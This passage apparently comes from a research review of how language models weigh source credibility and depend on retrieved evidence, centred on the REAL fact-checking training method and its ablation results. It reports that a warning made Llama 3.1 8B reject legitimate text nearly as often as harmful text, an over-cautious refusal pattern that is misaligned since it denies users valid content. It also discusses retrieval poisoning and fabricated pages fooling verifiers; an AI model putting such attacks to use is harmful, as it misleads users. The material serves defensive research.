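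The team did not test deliberately false labels, such as "high" on a fake and "low" on the real article. Training a model to follow labels makes correct ones more useful, but the model would presumably follow false ones too, which would make them more harmful. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of models that read images as well as text, warns that an attacker could exploit a source's identity to make false content look credible or to suppress accurate content.

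Later work still treats using a credibility rating and producing one as separate problems. *CrAM* (2024) reduces a model's attention weights on low-credibility documents and reports gains of over 20% in exact answers on two datasets, but it needs credibility scores from another source. *ReliableRAG* (2026) tests its method with both ideal scores, 10 for Wikipedia passages and 1 for fabricated ones, and scores produced by a model.

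Having a model judge its own documents seems to achieve less. *ConflictScore* (2026) reports a preliminary test in which GPT-OSS 20B assessed the documents' trustworthiness before rewriting an answer, which raised its score from 85.03 to 85.19. *Beyond Belief* (2026) found a larger effect on whether a model acts on what it reads. Llama 3.1 8B acted on harmful generated text at a rate of 0.98, which fell to 0.75 when it first rated the text's credibility and to 0.53 when it also received a warning. But the warning also lowered its rate for legitimate text from 0.96 to 0.78. That 18-point drop is close to the 22-point drop for harmful text, so the warning mostly made the model more cautious about everything. Warnings about a document's inferred intent might do the same.

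### Training a verifier to depend on its evidence

Knowing which source to trust is of little use if the verifier would give the same verdict without any evidence. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*. A model reads a claim with a set of sentences, gives a verdict and cites the sentences that support it. The researchers then delete the cited sentences and ask again, for four rounds. Once the evidence is gone, the verdict should change to "not enough evidence".

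The table shows each model's accuracy on FEVER claims that the evidence supports or refutes, and how much of that accuracy remained after the deletions.

| Model | Accuracy with all evidence | Share kept after one deletion | Share kept after four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 87.2% | 45% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 25% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 83.2% | 33% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 56% | 32% |
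| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96.2% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, REAL | 95.7% | 1% | 0% |

Deng and colleagues attribute the unchanged verdicts to stored knowledge. Some may instead be based on evidence the model did not cite, since a page often supports a claim in several places and the model may cite only one. Gemini and Qwen had almost stopped giving verdicts by the fourth round, as expected if they were running out of uncited evidence. Llama 3.1 8B still kept a third of its accuracy, which is harder to explain by uncited evidence alone.

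Ordinary fine-tuning raised Llama's accuracy by 13 points but almost eliminated its dependence on evidence. This is partly because the team left claims labelled "not enough evidence" out of the training data, so the model was never fine-tuned on an example where that was the right answer.

REAL, the team's training method, supplies such examples. The model sees every claim twice, once with all the sentences and once without the supporting ones, and learns to minimise

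L = −log P(correct verdict and evidence | claim, all sentences) − log P("not enough evidence", no citation | claim, remaining sentences)

The first term rewards the correct verdict when the evidence is present, and the second rewards withholding a verdict when it is missing. FEVER's annotators did not mark every relevant sentence, so the team also removed sentences that at least two of three other models identified as relevant.

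REAL trains the model on almost the same task as the FEVER test, so a near-perfect score on FEVER is unsurprising. Results on other datasets are more informative. Without further training, the model kept only 4% to 8% of its accuracy on claims about science, climate and COVID-19 after one deletion.

REAL targets verdicts that a model bases on stored knowledge or the claim alone. It should weaken lexical cues, since every claim with "did not" now also appears with the answer "not enough evidence". But when evidence is present, the phrase still appears with "refuted" more often than with "supported", so it could bias the verdict. The study did not test source labels, repetition or document order.

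REAL reduced accuracy most clearly on Climate-FEVER, where it scored 74.9%, compared with 84.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. On the other three datasets, the two methods were within about a point. Climate-FEVER consists of isolated sentences from several sources, and a cautious model may answer that they are insufficient. The test includes only claims with a definite verdict, so every such answer counts as an error, and some of the lost accuracy may reflect justified caution.

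A verifier that depends more on evidence could also be easier to deceive. If a fabricated page says that a well-known vaccine contains a poison, the model's stored knowledge is one of the few things that might stop it from accepting the claim. Training the model to base its verdict only on the page weakens that protection. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) cites an earlier attack, BadRAG, as evidence that systems that rely strongly on retrieved documents are vulnerable when those documents are wrong.

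Deng and colleagues removed true evidence but never replaced it with false evidence, so they did not test this. A direct test would replace the supporting sentences with fabricated ones that refute the claim, and compare how often the verdict changes before and after REAL. Including accurate but surprising evidence would show whether a model that resists the fabrications also resists corrections to its outdated knowledge.
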